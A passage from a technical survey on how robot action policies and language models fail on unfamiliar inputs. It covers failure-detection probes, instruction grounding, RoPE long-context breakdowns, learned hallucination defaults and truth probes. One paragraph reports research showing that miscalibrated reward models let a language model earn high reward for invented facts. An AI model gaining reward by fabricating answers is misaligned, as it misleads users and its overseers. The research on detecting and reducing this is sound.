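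They applied the probe, without refitting it, to a different change they call camera jitter, although it shifts the image and fills the exposed strip with black instead of moving the camera. The table includes a simpler monitor that uses the direction from the average activations of successful runs to those of failed runs.

| Layer-16 monitor | AUROC, black rectangle | AUROC, shifted image | AUPRC, black rectangle | AUPRC, shifted image |
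|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.654 | 0.635 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| Fitted probe | 0.972 | 0.689 | 0.352 | 0.062 |

The fitted probe lost most of its advantage over the simpler monitor when the images changed in a new way, much as probes on language models can fail on unfamiliar wording. This suggests that much of its earlier score depended on details of the runs with the rectangle. Its score on the new images is still above chance, but the probe may not be detecting failure. It could be detecting poor image quality in general, or how far the task has progressed, since a run that fails by running out of time always fails at the end.

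A third change, to the colours, produced no failures in 100 runs, so it could not test the probe. This result is strange because the policy failed 43 of 100 runs on unaltered images, and it makes comparisons between conditions harder to trust.

Mahato and Ren also measured how often warnings would occur in ordinary use. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs on unaltered images, and the layer-16 probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some warnings are inevitable at this threshold, because about 5% of steps in those runs must exceed it. Some may also have been correct, since OpenVLA often fails on unaltered images. Even so, a robot that stopped for help at each warning would stop about three times per task on average, which is too often to be useful.

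Other monitors have had harder tests. *VLA-Scope* (2026) combines the policy's last-layer activations with a record of its recent actions, and holds out one whole task at a time for testing. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, present a probe with upper limits on its rates of missed failures and false alarms. On unseen tasks, these limits held in 86% of test runs in the best setting, compared with at most 21% for the alternatives.

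Both of Mahato and Ren's monitors need examples of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) works without them by using the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the last-layer features lie from those of the training data. It pairs this with a second detector because the two catch different failures. In image classifiers, an unfamiliar picture can pass as familiar under this distance when its features have shrunk, and a robot monitor might fail in the same way.

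### Instructions that the policy encodes but does not follow

The instruction is also an input, and changing it reveals a failure that ordinary tests miss. Jiang and colleagues left the scene unchanged but named a different object that was visible and within reach. For example, in a scene where the demonstrations had always involved ketchup, the instruction might ask for milk. They tested two VLA policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future camera images.

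| Policy and setting | Reached for the newly named object | Completed the new task | Reached for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% |

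The policies make some use of language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated random sentence, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on the Object suite and from 98.0% to 11.7% on the Goal suite. The scene alone probably reveals less about the task in the Goal suite, where the tasks differ mainly in what the arm has to achieve.

To see where the instruction takes effect, they used a method called a layerwise action lens:

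1. Record one successful run per policy on an Object task.
2. At each point where the policy planned new movements, run the planning again with the same images, arm position and random starting numbers, but a different instruction. The arm does not carry out the result.
3. After every layer, at every refinement step, feed the intermediate representation into the policy's own final readout to get a provisional movement. For π0.5 this gives 18 layers times 10 steps, or 180 provisional movements.
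4. Compare each one with the movement from the same layer and step under the original instruction, by averaging the squared differences between their coordinates.

If the original instruction gives (0.2, 0.5) and the new one gives (0.4, 0.5), the difference is (0.04 + 0)/2 = 0.02. In general, random sentences changed the provisional movements most, naming another visible object changed them less, and naming something absent from the scene changed them least. The instruction therefore reaches the part of the network that plans movements. However, the measure gives only the size of a change, not its direction, so it can't show whether the arm's planned path moved towards the milk. The measurements also come from a single run per policy.

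Jiang and colleagues then averaged the activations over the words of the instruction for 60 combinations of scene and object. From these averages, linear probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly in both VLA policies. The instruction includes the object's name, so this result shows that later layers have not erased the name, but not that the policy has connected it to the right thing in the image.

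One further measurement of that connection estimates how much each kind of input contributes to the action expert through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. In simulated LIBERO tasks, the instruction's share was 26–28% for π0.5 and 19–23% for GR00T N1.7, and most of the rest came from images or the arm's state. The instruction could still have a large effect, since a few words can determine the whole task. The other measurement is a single example from π0.5. When the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, attention from the words for the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm picked it up.

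Training on LIBERO seems to have encouraged π0.5 to rely on the scene over the instruction. Jiang and colleagues broke the model's representations of the instructions into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation the scene explained beyond what the named object explained, and vice versa. After training on the robot tasks, the scene's separate contribution had risen and the object's had fallen for all 12 components, in every layer they analysed from the second onwards. In the demonstrations, each scene is usually paired with one target, so a policy can get low training loss by learning the scene and neglecting the words. The Waterbirds classifiers relied on backgrounds for much the same reason.

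Skills can become tied to objects in a similar way. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards. It did both almost perfectly but could not reliably rotate the banana. Their own policy could reliably rotate the banana. It keeps the pretrained image and language models frozen and feeds the object's location and the required skill into the action part as separate inputs.

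### Measured features and inferred ones

Lin and colleagues, Sawada and Kasahara, and the three studies that reported success rates on LIBERO-Plus measured the policies' behaviour, not their features. Their results can't show whether a policy failed because useful features vanished or because its action part mapped them to the wrong movements. A broken conversion from image to movement plausibly explains the camera failures, but this explanation is inferred from behaviour.

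Two groups measured activations directly: Mahato and Ren, and Jiang and colleagues. Neither reports feature norm, rank or concentration, so it is unclear whether a black rectangle makes OpenVLA's features shrink, as noise does in some image classifiers. Jiang and colleagues' findings concern changed instructions in familiar scenes, and may not explain what happens when the camera moves. Both sets of results are correlational, because neither group altered the activations to test whether the arm's behavior would change.

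An experiment with outdated features comes closer to testing cause and effect. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that runs its large vision-language model only occasionally, while a faster part reuses the stored features to control the arm. When those features were refreshed only every two seconds, a policy trained on up-to-date features succeeded in 61.4% of Spatial runs, compared with 97.5% for one trained at the refresh rate it was used with. The scene and instruction were ordinary, so the drop came from features that no longer matched the arm's surroundings. Training with features of varying ages, and supplying their age as an extra input, brought success back to 95.5% at the same refresh interval. The old features were evidently still usable, at least alongside the fresh images that the faster part also receives.

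## Language models on harder problems and overlong text

On harder problems, a few coordinates of a language model's final representation tend to carry slightly more of its squared length. Texts that the model predicts badly also tend to have more similar representations. Both effects are averages over many inputs, and neither shows that features shrink. Text longer than any in training causes a more abrupt failure, because the model has to relate words that are farther apart than any in its training text. Unfamiliar questions of ordinary length can produce fluent wrong answers, which tend towards a default that the model learned during fine-tuning.

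### From text to a hidden state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A transformer then updates these vectors layer by layer. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. The readout uses the last token's final hidden state to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. This final hidden state has the same role as the 2,048 numbers that ResNet-50 passes to its readout.

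Attention is the step that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each token, the layer multiplies the hidden state by three weight matrices to get three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The attention score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key, times a constant. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0 and values of (1, 0) and (0, 1), their weights are 88% and 12% and the output is (0.88, 0.12). Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weight matrices.

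### Harder problems and more concentrated hidden states

Jin and colleagues measured how concentrated the last token's final hidden state is in open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Their main measure was Top-k Energy, the share of the squared length in the largest k% of coordinates. They made tasks harder in four ways:

- Reasoning: they compared easy and hard mathematics problems.
- Answer choices: they added 5 or 10 plausible wrong options to multiple-choice questions that already had 10.
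- Conflicting information: they gave the model a text that contradicted what it had learned, such as a definition of a programming variable that called it a "random variable".
- Length: they placed the same question in 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of background text.

In all four, the harder versions produced more concentrated hidden states on average. Conflicting information raised Top-5% Energy in Qwen2.5-3B by about 6 percentage points. The extra answer choices raised concentration in nearly all 14 academic subjects tested.

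Another test with Qwen2.5-1.5B used inputs that were strange as well as hard. The question was always what colour mangoes are on the inside, and only the text before it changed.

| Text before the question | Top-5% Energy | Top-10% Energy |
|---|---|---|
| A related fact (bananas are white inside) | 57.2% | 67.2% |
| An unrelated fact (the capital of Canada) | 58.2% | 67.7% |
| A false statement (bananas are green inside) | 59.8% | 69.4% |
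| A single random word | 76.0% | 82.0% |

The random word had by far the largest effect, but it also shortened the prompt and removed a complete sentence, so the change in format may explain part of the effect.

### Averages and single problems

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in five difficulty levels, concentration in Qwen2.5-7B rose with each level, and its correlation with difficulty was above 0.89. That figure probably describes the averages for the five levels, because the relationship is much weaker across individual problems.

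Jin and colleagues also sampled 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, which rates difficulty on a scale from about 1 to 10. For Qwen2.5-7B, all the relationships between difficulty and concentration had p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷, but with 10,000 problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce so small a p-value. For two smaller models, they report correlations between difficulty and Top-5% Energy of 0.13 (Qwen2.5-3B) and 0.27 (Qwen2.5-1.5B). A straight-line relationship with difficulty therefore accounts for only about 2% and 7% of the variation between problems. This makes the concentration of one hidden state a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem that produced it, and Jin and colleagues describe the effect as noisy for individual examples.

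The pattern also depends on the layer. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation with Top-5% Energy was slightly negative (−0.07). Longer background text likewise had little effect on the middle layers and a clear effect only near the end of the network.

Jin and colleagues used the measure to choose worked examples for the prompt, picking ones whose concentration was similar to the new problem's. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 76.6% of MATH-500, compared with 75.2% for the best alternative. The difference is seven problems out of 500, which could easily be chance.

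Most of these experiments vary difficulty, not distance from the training data. A competition problem can be hard even if the training data contained thousands like it, and an easy question can be unlike the training data if it follows a meaningless word. Jin and colleagues could not measure this distance because the training data of these models are largely unknown. Two of their four methods also lengthen the prompt, so length may explain part of the effect they attribute to difficulty.

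Top-k Energy also cannot show whether features shrink, because it ignores vector length. Jin and colleagues also report the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which fell from 5,067 with a related fact to 3,689 with the random word. But this sum can fall even when length stays the same, if the vector becomes concentrated in fewer coordinates. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a length of 5, but their sums are 7 and 5.

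### Whether familiarity spreads a representation out

Jin and colleagues attribute the pattern to how familiar the input is. In their account, training gradually spreads the representation of a familiar input over many coordinates, but this process stays incomplete for unfamiliar ones.

To test this, they trained language models from random weights on artificial facts, each of which links two entities by a relation. Some facts follow from others by logical rules. For example, if relation 1 links x to y and relation 2 links y to z, then relation 3 links x to z. Each model had to predict the last entity in each fact. The table gives Top-5% Energy after 2,500 training steps for three model sizes.

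| Weights in the model | Memorised facts | Facts implied by long rules | Facts implied by short rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 billion | 26.11% | 26.03% | 26.26% |
| 0.17 billion | 27.64% | 27.58% | 27.76% |
| 1.34 billion | 29.60% | 29.75% | 30.11% |

Jin and colleagues call the last column out-of-distribution. In the largest model, accuracy fell from 81% to 63% to 38% across the three columns, while concentration rose steadily but by only half a percentage point in total. The smaller models show no clear trend. Jin and colleagues conclude that the pattern appears only when a model is large enough and has had enough training, although one model size is weak evidence for that.

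Both kinds of implied fact were new to the model, but the questions in the last column, which were based on short rules, often had several correct answers. The difference between the last two columns may therefore reflect ambiguity more than distance from the training data.

Measurements during training only partly support the account. In the largest model, Top-5% Energy for training facts rose from about 27.5% before training to a peak near 31.8%, then fell to 27.8% after 5,000 steps, while accuracy remained high. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a phase of selecting features followed by a phase of spreading them out. If spreading depended on familiarity, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar facts should widen in the second phase. It did not widen between steps 1,500 and 2,500, when concentration fell by 0.68 points for memorised facts and 0.73 points for the hardest ones.

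A spread-out vector isn't necessarily rich. If a vector's coordinates were drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, the largest 5% by magnitude would account for about 28% of its squared length. The model's value is close to this both before training, when it had learned nothing, and at the end of training.

Jin and colleagues also give a proof for a simplified model. Weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero, first shrinks this model's features. Errors on persistently hard examples later enlarge them. However, they trained the models on artificial facts without weight decay, so this mechanism cannot explain the first phase in those models. The proof also tracks the average absolute value of the coordinates, which falls when a vector shrinks even if its concentration stays the same.

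### Representations that become more alike

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, compared hidden states across inputs instead of coordinates within one vector. Their measure, representation dispersion, is the average cosine distance over all pairs of hidden states:

D = average of [1 − hᵢ · hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)]

It is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are all perpendicular.

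Researchers sorted 100,000 passages of 512 tokens by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Groups of passages with higher perplexity had lower dispersion. This held for Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral models, and for encyclopedia articles, news and medical papers. There was no clear relationship in early layers, but it was stronger in deeper layers and emerged mainly through training. Dispersion was also higher for sets of 100 test questions in which the model answered more questions correctly.

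Greater concentration and lower dispersion may have a common cause. The vectors (3, 3, 3, 3) and (3, −3, 3, −3) are perpendicular, so their cosine distance is 1. If the first coordinate dominates both, as in (5, 1, 1, 1) and (5, −1, 1, −1), the distance falls to 0.14. Hard inputs that all enlarge the same few coordinates would therefore produce both findings. If each input enlarged a different coordinate, as in (5, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 0), the vectors would be concentrated but still perpendicular. Measuring both concentration and dispersion on the same inputs would help distinguish these possibilities, but neither group reports doing so.

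Dispersion has some of the same limits as concentration. It ignores vector length, and some texts, such as a list of telephone numbers, are hard to predict without being unfamiliar. It also describes a set of inputs, so it cannot be used to flag a single bad answer. The evidence that it matters for performance is better than the evidence for concentration, because Li and colleagues lowered perplexity by adding a training term that pushes representations apart.

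Li and colleagues also found that language models differ from image classifiers, whose representations of images in the same class tend to bunch together late in training. They collected 500 groups of 100 passages, with every passage in a group followed by the same ten words. As a Llama model trained, its representations moved apart even for passages in the same group. Texts with the same continuation still differ in ways that may matter to a language model later.

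### How position becomes an angle

Overlong text causes a different problem, which starts inside attention. The dot product of a query and a key does not by itself depend on where the two tokens are. Most current models add this information with rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With d coordinates per head, pair j turns by

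θⱼ = 10,000^(−2j/d) radians per token, for j = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

Because the query and the key both rotate, the score depends only on the distance s between them. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, write it as a sum of waves:

a(s) = Σ [Aⱼ cos(sθⱼ) + Bⱼ sin(sθⱼ)]

Here Aⱼ and Bⱼ depend on the contents of the query and key. With 128 coordinates there are 64 pairs. The fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens, and the slowest about every 54,000. In a 4,096-token window, the fastest completes about 650 turns and the slowest less than 8% of one.

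A pair that turns once every 16,000 tokens, with A = 1 and B = 0, adds 1 to the score at distance 0, nothing at 4,000 and −1 at 8,000. A model trained on 4,000 tokens never receives a negative contribution from this pair for such a query and key, so it isn't trained to handle one. *Beyond Real* (2025) attributes part of the failure on long text to such unseen negative values.

Many pairs can have this problem. *CoPE* (2026) reports that 29 of 64 pairs never complete a turn during pretraining, as expected with a base of 500,000 instead of 10,000 and a window of 8,192 tokens. In *LeRoPE* (2026), a version of RoPE that learns its rotation speeds, the most influential group of pairs lowers scores or leaves them almost unchanged at trained distances, but raises them at longer distances. Without a correction, LeRoPE models deteriorated more sharply on long text than models with standard RoPE.

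### Runaway scores and diluted attention

Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA models, which Meta had trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. On books, the 7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 7.2 at that length and more than 1,000 at 4,096 tokens, comparable to that of an untrained model. They note that a model fails to answer a question at position 3,000 even when the answer is at position 2,900, only 100 tokens earlier, a distance it saw in training.

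They explain that large waves can cancel over the trained distances and add up outside them. To illustrate, they fitted a sum of RoPE's waves to random points at distances up to 2,048. The curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range but exceeded 8,000 outside it. They did not measure this curve in LLaMA, and penalizing large coefficients could remove the effect.

Rotation does not change a vector's length, so the attention score for a given query and key cannot exceed the product of their lengths. The score's growth is therefore bounded, unlike the growth of a ReLU network's outputs on ever larger inputs, but it can still be large enough to disrupt attention.

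*LM-Infinite* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured attention scores in Llama-2, which was trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens. On scientific papers of up to 8,000 tokens, the highest scores rose far above their usual range once the text exceeded the training length.

A distant token can interfere with a nearby one through softmax. Suppose a useful nearby token scores 8 and 2,000 others score 0. The useful token gets 60% of the attention. If a distant token then scores 15, the useful token's share falls to 0.09%, and almost all the output comes from the distant token's value.

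Attention can also fail when no score becomes very large. If the useful token still scores 8 but there are 32,000 other tokens at 0, its share of attention falls from 60% to 8.5%. Han and colleagues proved that if scores stay bounded, the entropy of the attention weights grows without limit as the text gets longer, and they observed the increase in Llama-2. *Jet-Long* (2026) still lists unseen angles, diluted attention and a tendency to neglect information in the middle of a text as the main obstacles for current models.

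Limiting attention to the most recent tokens would avoid both problems but create another by excluding the first few tokens of the text. Han and colleagues found that these tokens have hidden states far from all the others. Attention normally includes them in its averages, so removing them moves its output outside the range seen in training. The group's method, LM-Infinite, lets each token attend to the first few tokens and to a recent stretch no longer than the training length. It also treats any distance beyond the training length as equal to the training length. The table shows perplexity on scientific papers without retraining.

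| Model | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 3.8 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| LLaMA with LM-Infinite | 4.4 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Llama-2 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 8,500 |
| Llama-2 with LM-Infinite | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| MPT-7B | 5.5 | 250 | 1,100 |
| MPT-7B with LM-Infinite | 5.7 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

MPT-7B also fails on long text, although instead of using RoPE it subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens.

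The recovery shows that the models' learned features still worked once attention returned to familiar conditions. But it isn't evidence that the models could use the whole text, because LM-Infinite excludes the middle by default and nearby words are often enough to predict the next one. For tasks that depend on the middle, Han and colleagues let some layers also attend to the five highest-scoring tokens there.

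### Why rescaling positions helps

Chen and colleagues keep the whole text and compress its positions. Their method, position interpolation, replaces position m with mL/L′, where L is the training length and L′ is the new length. To extend a window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, it divides every position by four, so token 8,000 rotates as if it were token 2,000.

The compressed distances fall between whole numbers that occurred in training. Because the waves are smooth and these whole numbers are close together, the score stays near a straight line drawn between its values at the two neighbouring trained distances. If H is the largest amplitude of any pair's wave, the score differs from that line by at most about dH/295, or 0.43H when d is 128. This bound is about 600 times smaller than the general bound for unseen distances, although the ratio does not measure how much actual scores differ.

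In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, compressing the positions without further training gave a perplexity of 16.1 at 8,192 tokens. Another 200 steps of training lowered it to 7.1, slightly better than the original model at 2,048 tokens. Chen and colleagues also trained the model on long texts without compression, but after 10,000 steps the farthest distance from which it could reliably retrieve a hidden number had risen only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. Bringing the positions back into the familiar range was apparently much easier than teaching the model new ones.

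Compression makes neighbouring tokens harder to distinguish, because after a fourfold extension the fastest pair turns by only 0.25 radians per token instead of 1. On BoolQ, a set of short yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.2% with an 8,192-token window and to 64.7% with a 32,768-token window.

The fast pairs already complete many turns in training, so they do not need compression. The survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) describes how *YaRN* (2023) leaves those pairs alone, compresses the slow ones fully and compresses the ones in between by an amount that depends on their speed. After training on texts of 64,000 tokens, a model using YaRN could handle 128,000. Many developers instead raise the base in the formula for θⱼ, which slows the rotation, and train on longer texts.

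*Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) reuses a fixed set of rotation angles, so longer text never produces new ones. Models trained on sequences of 768 tokens kept nearly constant perplexity at lengths up to 16,000. Restarting the angles can give some token pairs the wrong relative rotation, so the preferred version uses rotation speeds that complete a whole number of turns before each restart.

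### Errors inside the supported length

A long context window can cause errors even when the model supports it. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) describes two kinds. In semantic reversal, changing only the distance reverses which of two tokens scores higher. For example, the query "country" might give "France" a score of 2cos(s), where s is the distance, from a pair of dimensions that rotates quickly, and "chair" a constant score of 1, from a pair that barely rotates. "France" scores higher at distance 0, but "chair" scores higher at the two thirds of distances where cos(s) is below 0.5. In positional insensitivity, moving a token by one place hardly changes its score, so the head cannot distinguish neighbouring positions.

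Putting more weight on the fast pairs helps distinguish neighbours but makes reversals more likely. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one comparison between two tokens cannot avoid both errors once the text exceeds some length. Their result applies to a single attention head with fixed queries and keys. It does not set a maximum length for a whole model, because the model's many heads could divide the work.

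Across 49 task settings, reasoning tasks suffered mainly from reversals and retrieval tasks mainly from insensitivity. Changing the strength of the fast pairs without retraining raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These gains suggest that some failures on long text come from how attention combines information the model already represents.

### A learned default for unfamiliar questions

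A short, well-formed question can also be unfamiliar, if it concerns facts that the model barely learned. Developers usually pretrain a model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model cannot easily learn to answer the fine-tuning questions that its pretraining did not prepare it for. It can still lower its loss on them by learning one best guess for all of them:

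P_unf = the P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ) over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples

Here L is the loss and sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i. The optimal constant solution of an ordinary classifier is similar but is calculated over all the training examples, not just the unfamiliar ones. Suppose 800 familiar questions have answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and 200 unfamiliar questions have answers split evenly between B and C. The best constant answer for all 1,000 gives B and C 30% each and A and D 20% each, whereas P_unf gives B and C 50% each.

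Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers arranged in this way. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave its correct answer a low probability. As test questions became less familiar, the fine-tuned model's probabilities approached 50% each for B and C. A second model, whose unfamiliar training examples had answers spread evenly over the four letters, approached 25% for each letter.

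Open-ended trivia questions gave a similar result. A model fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions did so more often as new questions became less familiar. Another model was fine-tuned with the same number of "I don't know" examples, but assigned regardless of familiarity, and it gave that answer about equally often to all questions. The first model's behavior therefore depended on which questions were paired with the answer, not just on how common the answer was.

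In reinforcement learning, a model's default response to unfamiliar questions depends on the rewards. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when they also took away 3 points for abstaining, and increasingly abstained when there was no penalty for it.

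Reward models, which score another model's answers during training, behaved the same way. If the unfamiliar examples they saw in training were all correct answers, they rated unfamiliar answers as correct, even false ones. A language model trained on such ratings could earn high rewards for invented facts. Kang and colleagues found that overestimated rewards did more harm than underestimated ones, and that reward models designed to avoid overestimates led to more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

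*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* found that models were slow to learn fine-tuning examples that contained new facts. As the models learned these examples, their tendency to give false answers rose in proportion.

In all these experiments, the default appears in the model's answers. Kang and colleagues did not measure hidden states, so their results do not show whether unfamiliar questions produce weaker or more concentrated features. They also classify a question as unfamiliar whenever the pretrained model answers it badly, even if the question is merely difficult. A model that guesses may still encode the correct answer, or a truth direction that marks its guess as false, without using either.

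## Truth probes on unfamiliar wording

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's hidden states whether a statement is true. It can be almost perfect on statements like its training examples and little better than guessing on others. The hidden states may still distinguish true from false when a probe fails in this way. The direction that separates them may have moved, or the probe may have learned some other property that coincided with truth in its training examples. There is evidence for each of these explanations, and telling them apart takes more than one probe.

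### Building a truth probe

The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Collect true statements and similar false ones.
2. Run the model on each statement and record its hidden state at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over several tokens.
3. Find a direction that separates the two groups, for example by subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones, or by logistic regression.
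4. Project the hidden state of a new statement onto that direction, and predict "true" if the result is above a threshold.

Suppose that in plain wording, true statements have the hidden state (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). They differ only in the first coordinate, so the probe predicts "true" when that coordinate is above 2. Now suppose unfamiliar wording rotates the pair by 90 degrees about its midpoint, to (2, 2) for true statements and (2, 0) for false ones. The first coordinate is now 2 for both, so the old probe can't separate them. The two groups are still as far apart as before, and a refitted probe that predicts "true" when the second coordinate is above 1 makes no errors.

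A rotation of 60 degrees would leave half the original gap along the old direction, since cos 60° is 0.5. Statements scatter around their group's average, so the groups would overlap more. A rotation of 180 degrees would make the old probe wrong every time.

### Rewording true and false statements

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether true and false statements stay separable when their wording becomes strange. They used ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and four datasets. True-False contains simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three datasets contain questions, and the researchers joined each question to one of its possible answers. MMLU covers exam subjects, OpenBookQA requires some reasoning, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

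They altered the statements in five ways:

- Typos: one to five random character changes.
- Punctuation: a stray mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters.
- Word order: sentences rearranged to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*.
- Translation: French and Spanish versions.
- Negation, which reverses whether the statement is true.

The researchers measured unfamiliarity by each altered dataset's average perplexity, which is high when a model predicts the text badly. Most of these models' training data is not public, but OLMo's is. For OLMo, the altered versions with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in its training data (a correlation of −0.69).

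Two of the three probes, one linear and one a small network with three hidden layers, read hidden states at the last token. The third, P(True), uses the model's output. Its prompt contains six worked examples and a question about whether the statement is correct. Its score is the probability of "correct" divided by the combined probability of "correct" and "incorrect".

Haller and colleagues trained new hidden-state probes on each altered dataset, so a low score can't result from an old probe that no longer fits. In the two-dimensional example, the refitted probe would have passed this test.

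On True-False, all three methods began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B (guessing would give 0.5). Their scores fell as perplexity rose, and the other three datasets showed a similar pattern.

Translation and negation were exceptions. Translation lowered the non-linear probe's score without noticeably raising perplexity, and negation changed neither the score nor the perplexity. Earlier researchers had found that truth probes fail on negated statements, but Haller and colleagues conclude that those failures came from the old probes rather than the hidden states.

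The results support the claim that truth becomes harder to read from the last token at the chosen layer, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that the models' knowledge is brittle. The researchers chose that layer using the original statements, and another layer or token might have worked better on the altered ones. Some alterations may also remove the fact being tested, since a typo in a name or date can make it unclear which one the writer meant.

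### How to read the slopes

Haller and colleagues summarised the decline by fitting a straight line to AUROC against perplexity and reporting its "standardized slope". For Llama 3.1 8B on True-False, the slopes are −0.64 for P(True), −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the non-linear one. The paper's appendix swaps the last two values, but they differ by only 0.03, well within their standard errors of 0.07 to 0.08.

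The paper's standardized slopes show which declines in AUROC are steeper, but the usual interpretation of their size can't apply. Normally, a standardized slope of −0.43 means that AUROC falls by 0.43 standard deviations when perplexity rises by one standard deviation. With a single predictor, that slope equals the correlation and cannot go below −1, but several of the paper's slopes do, and one reaches −5.30. A slope of −0.43 also does not mean that AUROC itself falls by 0.43.

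This matters for the results on model size:

| Llama model | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| 8 billion weights | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| 70 billion weights | −1.53 | −0.37 |

The largest model is by far the least robust when measured with the non-linear probe, while robustness appears to improve slightly with size when measured with P(True). The largest model's steep slope, meaning its loss of AUROC per unit of perplexity, could partly reflect the perplexity scale. Suppose the same typos lower AUROC by 0.2 in two models, but raise perplexity by 200 in the small model and by 100 in the large one, because the large one predicts text better. The large model's slope would then be twice as steep, even though AUROC fell by the same amount in both.

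A slope can also be flat because the probe worked poorly from the start. Haller and colleagues left the 1-billion-weight Llama out of this comparison because its AUROC started at 0.59 and had little room to fall. The 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 has the flattest non-linear slope on True-False, −0.07, but its linear probe's slopes and their standard errors all round to zero on all four datasets, as they would if that probe had never worked.

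Truth probes decline on unfamiliar wording even when the model answered the original question correctly. Haller and colleagues selected the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in a standard test. The probes scored higher on these questions than on the full set, but their scores declined at least as fast. For P(True), the slope was −0.67 on the selected questions and −0.59 on the full set. For the non-linear probe, the slopes were −0.67 and −0.53. Because the selection was based on answers to the original wording, the result does not show that the model could still answer the altered questions when its hidden states no longer separated true from false.

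### Probes taken from another task

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, studied a related kind of probe, which predicts whether the model's own answer is correct. They trained probes on some datasets and tested them on increasingly different ones. Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, is based on how correct the remaining answers are as the ones the probe scored lowest are discarded first. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for a random one, and negative for one that is worse than random.

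The table gives averages over three datasets of short answers for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Probe's training data | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Many other datasets, some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

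The probability the model assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 without any training and beat both probes on every unfamiliar dataset. For long answers, such as summaries, that probability was useless (−0.01). On these answers, the middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on the dataset it was trained on and at most 0.12 on others.

To see what had changed, Stacey and colleagues projected hidden states onto the two directions that best predicted correctness in the training data. Correct and incorrect answers were partly separate when the directions came from the same dataset, but largely overlapped when they came from a different task. Linear probes trained and tested within each dataset still performed well, so the hidden states still contained information about correctness but encoded it differently. Similarly, refitting an image classifier's last layer can recover bird labels that the original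 layer gets wrong.

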